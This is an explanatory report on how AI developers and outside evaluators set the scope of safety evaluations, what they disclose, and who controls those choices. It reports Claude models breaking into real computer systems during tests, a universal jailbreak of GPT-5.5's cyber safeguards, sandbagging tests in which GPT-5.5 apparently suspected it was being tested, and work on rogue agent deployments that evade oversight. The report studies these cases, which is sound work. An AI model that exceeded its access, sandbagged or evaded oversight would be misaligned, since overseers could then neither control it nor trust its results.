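# Who defines the scope of AI evaluations and how evaluation boundaries are disclosed

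## What the scope of an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers, the companies and groups that train AI models and decide on their release, evaluate their own models. Private testing firms, academic groups and government agencies act as outside evaluators. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what protections to release it with. No evaluation covers everything. Someone chooses which models, versions and risks to test, under what conditions and with how much effort, and what to claim based on the results. These choices make up the evaluation's scope, and its boundary is the line between what the scope includes and what it leaves out.

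The word "evaluation" has no settled meaning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by more than 100 experts, use it broadly for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes a narrower sense, which covers only tests of the model and its outputs and excludes studies of what happens once people use the model.

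Four kinds of evaluation are common. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which lets people compare models. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses, and they can change tactics as they go. A human uplift study gives some people a model and others only a baseline such as the internet, then compares how well the two groups do at a task. A safeguard test measures how well a model's refusals and filters withstand attempts to bypass them.

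These kinds of evaluation can produce quite different results for the same danger. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the testing company Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attack seeking help with chemical weapons breaks the safeguards at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure the safeguards, so they can't be used to work out how much either model knows about chemical weapons or how far a novice would get with its help.

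### Four boundaries that people confuse

People who disagree about whether an evaluation was too limited may have different limits in mind. They may be thinking of which models anyone reviewed, what the evaluator tested on those models, what people concluded from the results, or what they published.

Part of an evaluation's scope is which models it covers. A developer may have systems that only its staff use, older models still in service, and variants for particular customers, and a review can include or exclude any of these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the dates it covers and another on unreleased models. Its chapter on misalignment (a model's tendency to act against human intentions) deals separately with models other than Mythos 5 and one it names only as "Model 2". In the United States, a classified threshold determines which models fall under one kind of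 government review, and the models it excludes have no results from that review.

An evaluation's results are separate from the conclusions drawn from them, because the same result can support a modest claim but not a broad one. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) borrows two questions from the meetings where young scientists learn to critique research papers: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? These questions are also useful for reading what AI companies write. Most readers will take a developer's claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" to mean more than it does. As Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

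An evaluation's name can also suggest a broader conclusion than its results support. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "Safety Index" that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company is open about this scope and calls the index a first step. It also mentions recent incidents in which models did damage while pursuing their goals. A model could refuse harmful requests very reliably and still behave like that, so anyone who reads "safety" in its ordinary sense will think the index covers more than it does. Readers can also conclude too much from an evaluation that finds no problems. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, since flaws often escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources.

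Developers and outside evaluators also limit what they publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Gray Swan, an outside evaluator, publishes every result but keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in anyone's training data.

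A short statement can make this boundary visible. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a non-profit evaluator. They disclosed in two paragraphs at the top that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing.

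How much a developer tests and how much it publishes can vary independently. A developer might test widely and publish one page, or run three tests and publish every transcript. Both could fairly be called "incomplete", but the label is not very useful because the first developer would need to publish more and the second would need to test more.

### What goes into a test

The remaining boundary, between what the evaluator does and does not test on a model, accounts for most of the detail. Drawing it involves at least eight choices.

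| Choice | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|
| Risk areas | Which harms to look for, such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks |
| Checkpoint | Which saved version of the model to test; it may differ from the version that the public gets |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters stay on |
| Tools | Whether the model can search the web, run code or reach the internet |
| Elicitation | How much effort to put into drawing out the model's full ability, through prompts, computing power or further training |
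| Time | How many days the evaluator has, and how many attempts the model or the attacker gets |
| Access level | Whether the evaluator can only send queries or can also see the model's reasoning, documentation or internal workings |
| Threshold | Which result counts as a cause for concern |

The checkpoint matters because an evaluation result applies to the specific version tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that even small changes to an application built on a model, including extra training by a customer, can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override its safety features.

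Testing a model with safeguards on and testing it with safeguards off are both legitimate, but they answer different questions, so neither can replace the other. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do usually want safeguards off, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. Safeguards need to be on when the question is what a member of the public could get out of the product.

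Test conditions can also differ from what the evaluator intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models ran without cyber safeguards by design, but they could reach the internet only because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 also ran without those safeguards, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A scope description written beforehand would have been wrong about internet access in the first three incidents, though not in the institute's test.

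An evaluator's level of access tends to determine several of the other choices about scope. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a minimum level of access for the most advanced models under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Evaluators would be able to query the model, use several checkpoints, read its written-out reasoning, and turn its input and output filters on or off. They would also get "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse, and at least 20 business days. An evaluator who cannot turn off the filters may be unable to tell whether the model declined a request or a filter blocked it.

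The list of eight is not exhaustive. Bengio and colleagues note that red-teaming results also depend on who is on the team and what instructions they have. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops that the European Commission's AI Office convened, argues that an evaluation also has to take account of how people will get access to the model, what platform it will be part of, and how its outputs could lead to harm. For example, the same answer to a chemistry question carries a different risk in a restricted corporate tool than in a model that anyone can download and alter.

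### When people make these choices

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Choices about an evaluation's scope are spread unevenly over these stages. Risk areas tend to be settled first, since many developers name them in a safety framework, a standing policy that can predate the model. The checkpoint and safeguards are chosen later, once the developer has several saved versions and is still adjusting what the model refuses. An outside evaluator who arrives at that point may get whichever version is ready that week, and a planned release date limits the time for testing.

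The threshold is the choice evaluators can most easily leave until too late. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) advises evaluators to define the acceptable range of results before they run the test. Otherwise they could explain away a bad result.

Formal regulatory review, in which an authority examines a system using legal powers, comes late in this sequence, if it happens at all. This does not include voluntary or contractual testing by a government agency, even before release. By the time of a formal review, the developer has usually chosen what to test and obtained the results. It has often also decided how much risk to accept, and as of February 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

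### Five tests out of 24

A true sentence can leave out a lot. Suppose a developer names four risk areas: biology, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The model can run in three configurations: without safeguards, with safeguards, and with safeguards plus web and coding tools. It also has two checkpoints, an early one and the one the developer will release. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations.

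The evaluator has time for five tests, all on the early checkpoint. The first two cover biology and cyberattacks without safeguards, and the other three cover biology, cyberattacks and manipulation with safeguards. Every result falls below the threshold for concern. The developer announces that the model passed all tests.

The announcement is true, but it does not cover 19 combinations, including all 12 on the checkpoint that people will use and all six that involve loss of control. A reader who assumes that every combination passed is guessing about most of them.

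Readers can sometimes infer a little about the rest from the five. If the model without safeguards could not help with a biological attack, despite a serious effort to elicit that ability, adding refusals is unlikely to make it more capable. Adding tools might, and so might the further training between the early checkpoint and the released one. Each such inference needs its own argument, and the statement "passed all tests" doesn't provide one.

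It is tempting to report coverage as a percentage, in this case 5 ÷ 24, or about 21%. As a description of the grid that is correct. As a measure of safety it fails, because the combinations differ in importance. Suppose that the four combinations with the released checkpoint, safeguards and tools carry 20% of the total concern each, and the other 20 carry 1% each. The evaluator's five tests then cover 5% of what matters. A different five, made up of those four and any one other, would cover 81%. Both selections come to 21% of the grid. (The weights are as invented as the rest, and in practice nobody knows them with much confidence.)

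The percentage also depends on who defines the grid. If the developer drops loss of control from its list of risk areas, 18 combinations remain and coverage rises to 28%, even though the evaluator has run no extra tests. If the developer adds a fifth risk area, coverage falls to 17%, so a developer that considers risks more thoroughly looks worse on this measure.

Real grids are far larger. Eight choices with only two options each would already give 256 combinations, so evaluators can test only a small part of the possible space, and doing so is not a sign of bad faith. Readers need to know which part they tested and who chose it.

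### Who picks the questions and who runs the test

The last point is easy to miss when a report carries an outside evaluator's name. Bogen sorts assessments by breadth of inquiry and by independence. Breadth runs from exploratory (an open-ended search for harms) through structured (a set list of harms) and focused (one harm in depth) to specific (one harm assessed against a defined metric or requirement). Independence runs from low to high. On this account, it depends both on who employs the testers and on how far the organisation under examination controls which systems are included, what questions the evaluator may ask, and whether the findings are made public.

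An evaluation's breadth and independence can vary separately. A company's own staff can have more freedom to explore than a complete outsider who checks only one number. In the example above, an outside firm could have run exactly the five tests the developer had picked, without choosing any of the questions.

Bogen compares two audits of hiring software, both narrow and limited to preset definitions and metrics. HireVue retained an auditing firm and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report, which did not disclose how much HireVue may have influenced the wording of the findings. Pymetrics worked with academic researchers, who published their contract, protocol and budget and took payment as a research grant before delivering results. Their contract also barred the company from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. This gave outsiders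 much better grounds for trusting the pymetrics audit, although other scholars still saw a conflict of interest.

AI developers now openly try to shape what outside assessors test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to cover and seven principles it wants them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. A developer can have a legitimate reason to do this, since it knows best where its systems are weak. How far such a list narrows an assessment depends on whether assessors may add other areas. Gray Swan's own researchers, by contrast, write the benchmarks and run them on each new release.

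Evaluators with that freedom usually have less access. Bogen observes that evaluators with no formal relationship to a developer can often probe only the public version of a system, and only after release. They would struggle to reach the early checkpoint in the example, or any configuration without safeguards. Evaluators who have an agreement get more access, but they also have more to lose if they displease the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that current third-party assessment mostly measures what models can do and pays much less attention to a company's security, platform controls and governance. It also finds that evaluators depend on company goodwill. Guaranteed access would reduce that dependence, but an evaluator could still choose to test only capabilities.

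## How developers decide what to test

A developer has usually decided which dangers to look for before an outside evaluator gets access to its model. It sets them out in its safety framework, along with what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but developers still write their own.

Companies revise these frameworks often, so it matters which version applies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's Gemini models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found no newer version in late September.

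OpenAI works from two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets Californian and EU law. The *Preparedness Framework* was still in use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to revise the framework because recent models and incidents required a broader approach.

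### Which risks make the list

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
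| Dropped or left for later | Self-replication as an automatic trigger (dropped in 2024); automated research outside AI | Pre-release tests for manipulation; ways to assess nuclear and radiological threats | A settled threshold for manipulation, which is still "exploratory" |
| Who can propose a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, five named officers or executive leadership | Not stated |
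| Who reviews or approves it | Board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Legal team runs the process; two boards oversee material changes | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

Developers can test for a risk that is not on the list. Anthropic runs cybersecurity tests, including the ones in which Claude models broke into real systems, but its policy has no cyber threshold (a level of hacking ability at which Anthropic has said in advance what it would do).

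The companies also differ in how they treat nuclear weapons. Google includes them in its weapons category. Anthropic's thresholds now mention only chemical and biological weapons, although a threshold it added in March 2025 also covered radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI lists nuclear threats but builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones because, it says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That is a fair reason for OpenAI not to test for nuclear risks alone, but it does not establish whether anyone else is testing for them.

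The table's last two rows matter because whoever can change the list can change the tests. Anthropic's arrangement is the clearest because two named people propose changes and the board decides. Google's is the hardest to follow. A member of the research group GovAI reviewed the new version in Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and pointed out that Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

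Google and OpenAI have also reorganised the staff who do this work. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported for the Russian technology site iXBT that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move in September from DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The wording of the published frameworks did not change in either case.

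### What happened when OpenAI dropped persuasion

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category that had been in its first Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that testing whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy had gone from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harms that meet a specific definition, and that persuasion did not meet it.

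In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's case for removing manipulation from its list unconvincing. He quoted the top threshold from the first version, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. It is hard to see how such a model could fail to cause severe harm. OpenAI made a better argument a year later, when it put manipulation back on the list in the document it wrote to satisfy the law. It argued that monitoring after release is the best defence against influence operations, since the harm comes from how people use a model at scale. OpenAI has still set no risk tiers for manipulation and still prefers monitoring to testing before release.

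Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped the category, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported. Google then ran tests, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, including a section on testing by outsiders. Both companies describe their work on the subject as exploratory, so better science does not explain the difference. OpenAI treated the field's immaturity as a reason to rely on monitoring, while Google tested despite it.

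### Setting the threshold

After identifying a risk, developers must decide what level of ability would make a model too dangerous. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause it. In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. There are two so far, one for weapons and one for models that can understand their own situation and evade basic oversight. The Frontier Risk reviewer welcomed the earlier warning but noted that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google does not explain in practical terms.

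Numerical thresholds give developers limited help in deciding what to test. A company could meet Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research in either of two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could run at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, if more computing power and better algorithms would normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

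Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold for AI-accelerated research twice since February, even though the definition looks precise. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools sped up research a great deal but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In the change log, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

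In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors it had based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed progress. But Anthropic therefore determined that it had crossed one of its most important thresholds using a forecast, which outsiders can't rerun as they could a test.

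### Picking tests that stand in for it

Developers can't measure most of these thresholds directly. For example, they can't safely let a novice try to build a biological weapon to find out whether a chatbot helps. Developers instead use proxies, which are safer tasks that should be hard for a model without the dangerous ability.

OpenAI runs automated proxy tests before release and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new risk tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. After a high score, the company looks at further evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier because it could not rule that out.

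Google uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set somewhat below the critical level, so that it has warning before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches the alert threshold and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but a company under pressure to release a model would also want to move it, and the published rule doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

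Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024. It now requires an argument that the risk is acceptable, supported by whatever evidence suits the model. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

### Choosing the checkpoint and the effort

Google assesses various checkpoints during development and requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company. It exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Later versions count as the same model when their basic abilities come from the same original training run, so they don't automatically get a full assessment.

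Anthropic used to have more concrete rules for how hard to push a model during a test. Its 2023 policy required staff to use 1% of the computing power on elicitation and to test early enough to leave a sixfold safety margin before the next threshold. The 2024 revision replaced both figures with a general duty to match the effort that a likely attacker would make. This is a better standard, since attackers don't limit their effort to a fixed percentage, but it is much harder to check because a reader would need to know what effort Anthropic expected and whether its testers matched it.

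The old figures had not guaranteed good tests either. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the first year left out basic techniques, including best-of-N, in which the tester takes several answers and keeps the best, and asking the model to reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the resulting risk was minimal. OpenAI accounts for some of this uncertainty by treating the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what the model can do.

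### When a changed model needs new tests

Each developer has a rule about when further training or better tools call for another look at a model it has already assessed.

Anthropic once used a nearly mechanical rule to decide when to test its models. From October 2024, the rule called for a full assessment whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with efficiency gains, had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any newly released model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it produces an analysis within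 30 days.

OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work because the new model will get its own report, but the old model may stay in service without an updated one.

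Google applies two criteria to later versions of a model. The version must have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better, and Google must believe that the increase could undermine its case for accepting the risk. Staff check each version against these criteria at the end of a round of further training, using facts such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the tests for dangerous abilities.

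All of these rules are difficult to apply because the developer has to know something about how the model has changed before it can decide whether to find out more. A quick screening test is a reasonable solution if it detects the changes that matter. If a developer gives a model extra training on laboratory troubleshooting, for example, the model's general benchmark scores might hardly change even as it becomes considerably more useful to someone making a pathogen. Google's lighter danger tests could detect this, but they are optional.

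### Approving the result

At Anthropic, in-house experts write the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to accept it. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust must also approve the choice of outside reviewers. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. At least 200 employees receive the full text, which gives them a chance to object. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviews the misalignment assessment. This review may find mistakes, but it provides little independent assurance because the assessment is about whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

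At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google refers only to a governance function. At all three companies, then, the people who make the final decision on whether the tests were good enough are also responsible for the company's success.

### How much the frameworks pin down

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI measured how much these documents commit developers to in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

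Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 companies would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on the difficulty of the science. The gap between the median company and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

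The frameworks were hard to check for two reasons. Companies used discretionary wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders could rarely show that a company had broken a commitment. Companies also promised to develop protections later without describing them, so outsiders could not judge whether these plans were adequate until the danger was already present.

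Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. A low score therefore doesn't show that a company tests badly. The study also predates the current Anthropic and Google frameworks and OpenAI's legal one, so Anthropic's 34% isn't an assessment of its present policy.

Developers' revised policies still leave some decisions for later. Google now says that it may choose specific protections when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic says that it can't yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one. However, Anthropic has added regular Risk Reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed these as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI also thought it better for a company to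 be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

### Should developers have this much control?

One argument for leaving these choices to developers is that they know their models best. This is most convincing for automated research. Google expects that outsiders might put more effort than it does into misusing a model, but not into using one to speed up AI research, so its own records of progress are the best available evidence. Outsiders could not have set that test without those records. This is a reason to consult the developer and make it share its records, but it doesn't follow that the developer should also decide which results are acceptable.

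The need for speed is a stronger argument for letting developers decide what to test. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of internal results and some expert assessments. A committee that met quarterly would have been too slow. But OpenAI was tightening its precautions, and loosening them is seldom so urgent. A rule could let developers add risks and tests immediately but require them to publish their reasons before removing any. Anthropic already has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, while OpenAI has up to 30 days afterwards to publish material changes to its legal framework.

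Supporters of discretion also argue that fixed lists miss new risks. Developers sometimes use their freedom to look further. In late 2025 Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and it promised sabotage risk reports for later, more capable models without waiting for proof. But discretion helps only if developers look for new risks, and when Stelling and colleagues checked for commitments to search for unknown risks, most companies scored close to zero. OpenAI widened its monitoring of models in training only after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early results from Astra. Until then it had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.

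The case against letting developers decide what to test is that they have an interest in the result. A threshold that stops a release costs money, and a rival may not stop. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allow for this in writing. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google takes account of what other public models can already do, and Anthropic says that it can't commit to following its own industry-wide recommendations alone. Each company's reasoning is sound, since holding back achieves little if a rival releases the same ability the next week. The worry is that if every company measures itself against the others, they can all lower their standards without any of them breaking a rule.

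Developers' interest in the result does not determine every decision they make. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold, and Anthropic told investors that it had crossed a line it would have been more comfortable not to cross. Such decisions are evidence of good faith, but they are also the easiest for outsiders to see, whereas a company's decision not to add a risk to its list leaves no trace.

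Even when a change to testing is well documented, the reason for it can be hard to judge. In 2024 Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the deadline was leading to rushed, weaker tests and that the extra days had improved the results. A sceptic would say that the company missed a deadline and gave itself a longer one. The public record is consistent with both accounts, and it is available only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

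## How outside evaluators and developers agree on what is tested

An outside evaluator needs the developer's consent to test a model before its release, and the two sides set the terms in a contract. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that evaluators and developers almost always negotiate these contracts privately and case by case, so regulators and the public rarely see what an evaluator has agreed to. Most of the public evidence about these terms comes from notes that evaluators attach to their own reports, much of it from METR.

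### Who gets invited

The developer decides whether to invite outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) how its members make this decision. They rely on internal evidence about how close the model is to one of their thresholds, how they plan to release it, which risks worry them and whether their own staff have the right expertise.

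An evaluator needs a developer's invitation unless it can get the model some other way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of these in partnership with a developer. The other three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek or Qwen families, which anyone can download and run.

Developers differ in how readily they invite outside evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with evaluators at the start of 2026, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers, which makes it hard for readers to question them. The paper reports no known outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

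Evaluators also turn work down because there are few of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on this kind of testing. By its estimate, METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. Evaluators favour models that seem especially risky, or engagements that let them try a new kind of access.

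Funding can also affect who does the work. Evaluators generally get their money from a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, although companies give it free use of their models. It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

Someone other than management can sometimes request a review, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can for the company's Risk Report. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August edition. METR reviewed two sections of that edition anyway and published the results in October and November.

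### Who sets the questions

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments into three functions, which give the evaluator very different amounts of control over the questions.

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator may rerun tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. A reviewer might ask, for example, whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a good grasp of microbiology.
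- **Robustness** means testing the developer's safety claims with methods that the evaluator chooses. This includes open-ended testing and attempts to break the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff. A biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company then uses itself.

An evaluator hired for confirmation can point out gaps but works within the developer's framework. One hired for supplementation does not check the developer's claims. Only robustness work lets the evaluator choose methods freely, and even then the developer may have chosen which risk to assess. If a report mentions "third-party assessment" without naming which of these functions it served, readers therefore can't tell who controlled it.

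The Frontier Model Forum lets the developer choose an assessment's purpose, who does it, when, in how much depth and with what access. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold. That saves scarce evaluators for the models that need them most, but the developer's own tests determine how far the model is judged to be from a threshold. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will order too little outside scrutiny to discover the mistake. The forum also allows a company's own staff to do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work.

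Outside evaluators and developers often each decide part of what is tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests and the institute's experts decided how to get the model to answer them. The experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that worked across the requests. OpenAI's choice of requests does little to weaken that result, because the safeguards failed on the company's own examples. If the safeguards had held, the finding would have applied only to requests that OpenAI had thought of.

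Outside evaluators who review a written risk assessment start from the developer's argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, lists the material METR received, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could challenge Anthropic on each step of its argument, but Anthropic had decided what the argument was, and the argument relied heavily on evidence that the public can't see.

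METR had more control in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR examined how each company used and monitored AI internally, a much wider scope than whether one new model was safe to sell. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

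### How much of the model the evaluator sees

The developer also chooses which version to supply and how much access to give the evaluator, usually weighing the value of the test against security and the demands on its staff. These choices affect what an evaluator can conclude, even from the same test.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause the company to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. It found none in comparison samples without the threat. If Apollo had seen only the answers,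 it would have had much less reason to question the reassuring result.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels (AL1 to AL3), each including everything in the one below. AL1 is the minimum for the EU Code of Practice described earlier.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | What the developer explains | What the evaluator can conclude |
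|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, several checkpoints, "helpful-only" versions, written-out reasoning, filters on or off | The standing instructions and tools the model has, the broad topics in its training data, its safeguards, and basic assertions about internal tests | Basic assurance that there are no obvious dangers or weaknesses |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, the probability the model gives each possible word, and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its internal tests, and detailed settings | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how its safeguards stand up to a targeted attack |
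| AL3 | The model's internal activity, full control over further training, and direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | The most accurate estimate available, including whether the model may be hiding abilities and whether the developer's reported results are right |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. It argues that developers could already offer AL2 safely. It reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying AL3's full internal access on a closed model (one the public cannot download). The evidence for AL3 therefore comes from experiments with open models, where such access has exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary queries missed.

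Even AL1 is more than many evaluators get. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most could only send queries and read the answers. They also faced software faults, tight query limits and model updates that invalidated earlier results. When their servers were busy, some developers switched to weaker versions of a model without telling the evaluator. Developers often declined to rule out training on the evaluator's questions, which could make the same test unreliable for later models.

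The terms for levels of access are not settled either. Evaluators call access "black-box" if they see only inputs and outputs, "white-box" if they see everything inside the model, and "grey-box" if they see something in between. *Expanding External Access* counts reading the model's reasoning as black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box. Two reports that use only these labels could describe the same arrangement differently, so it is safer for a report to list what the evaluator could do.

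### How long the evaluator has

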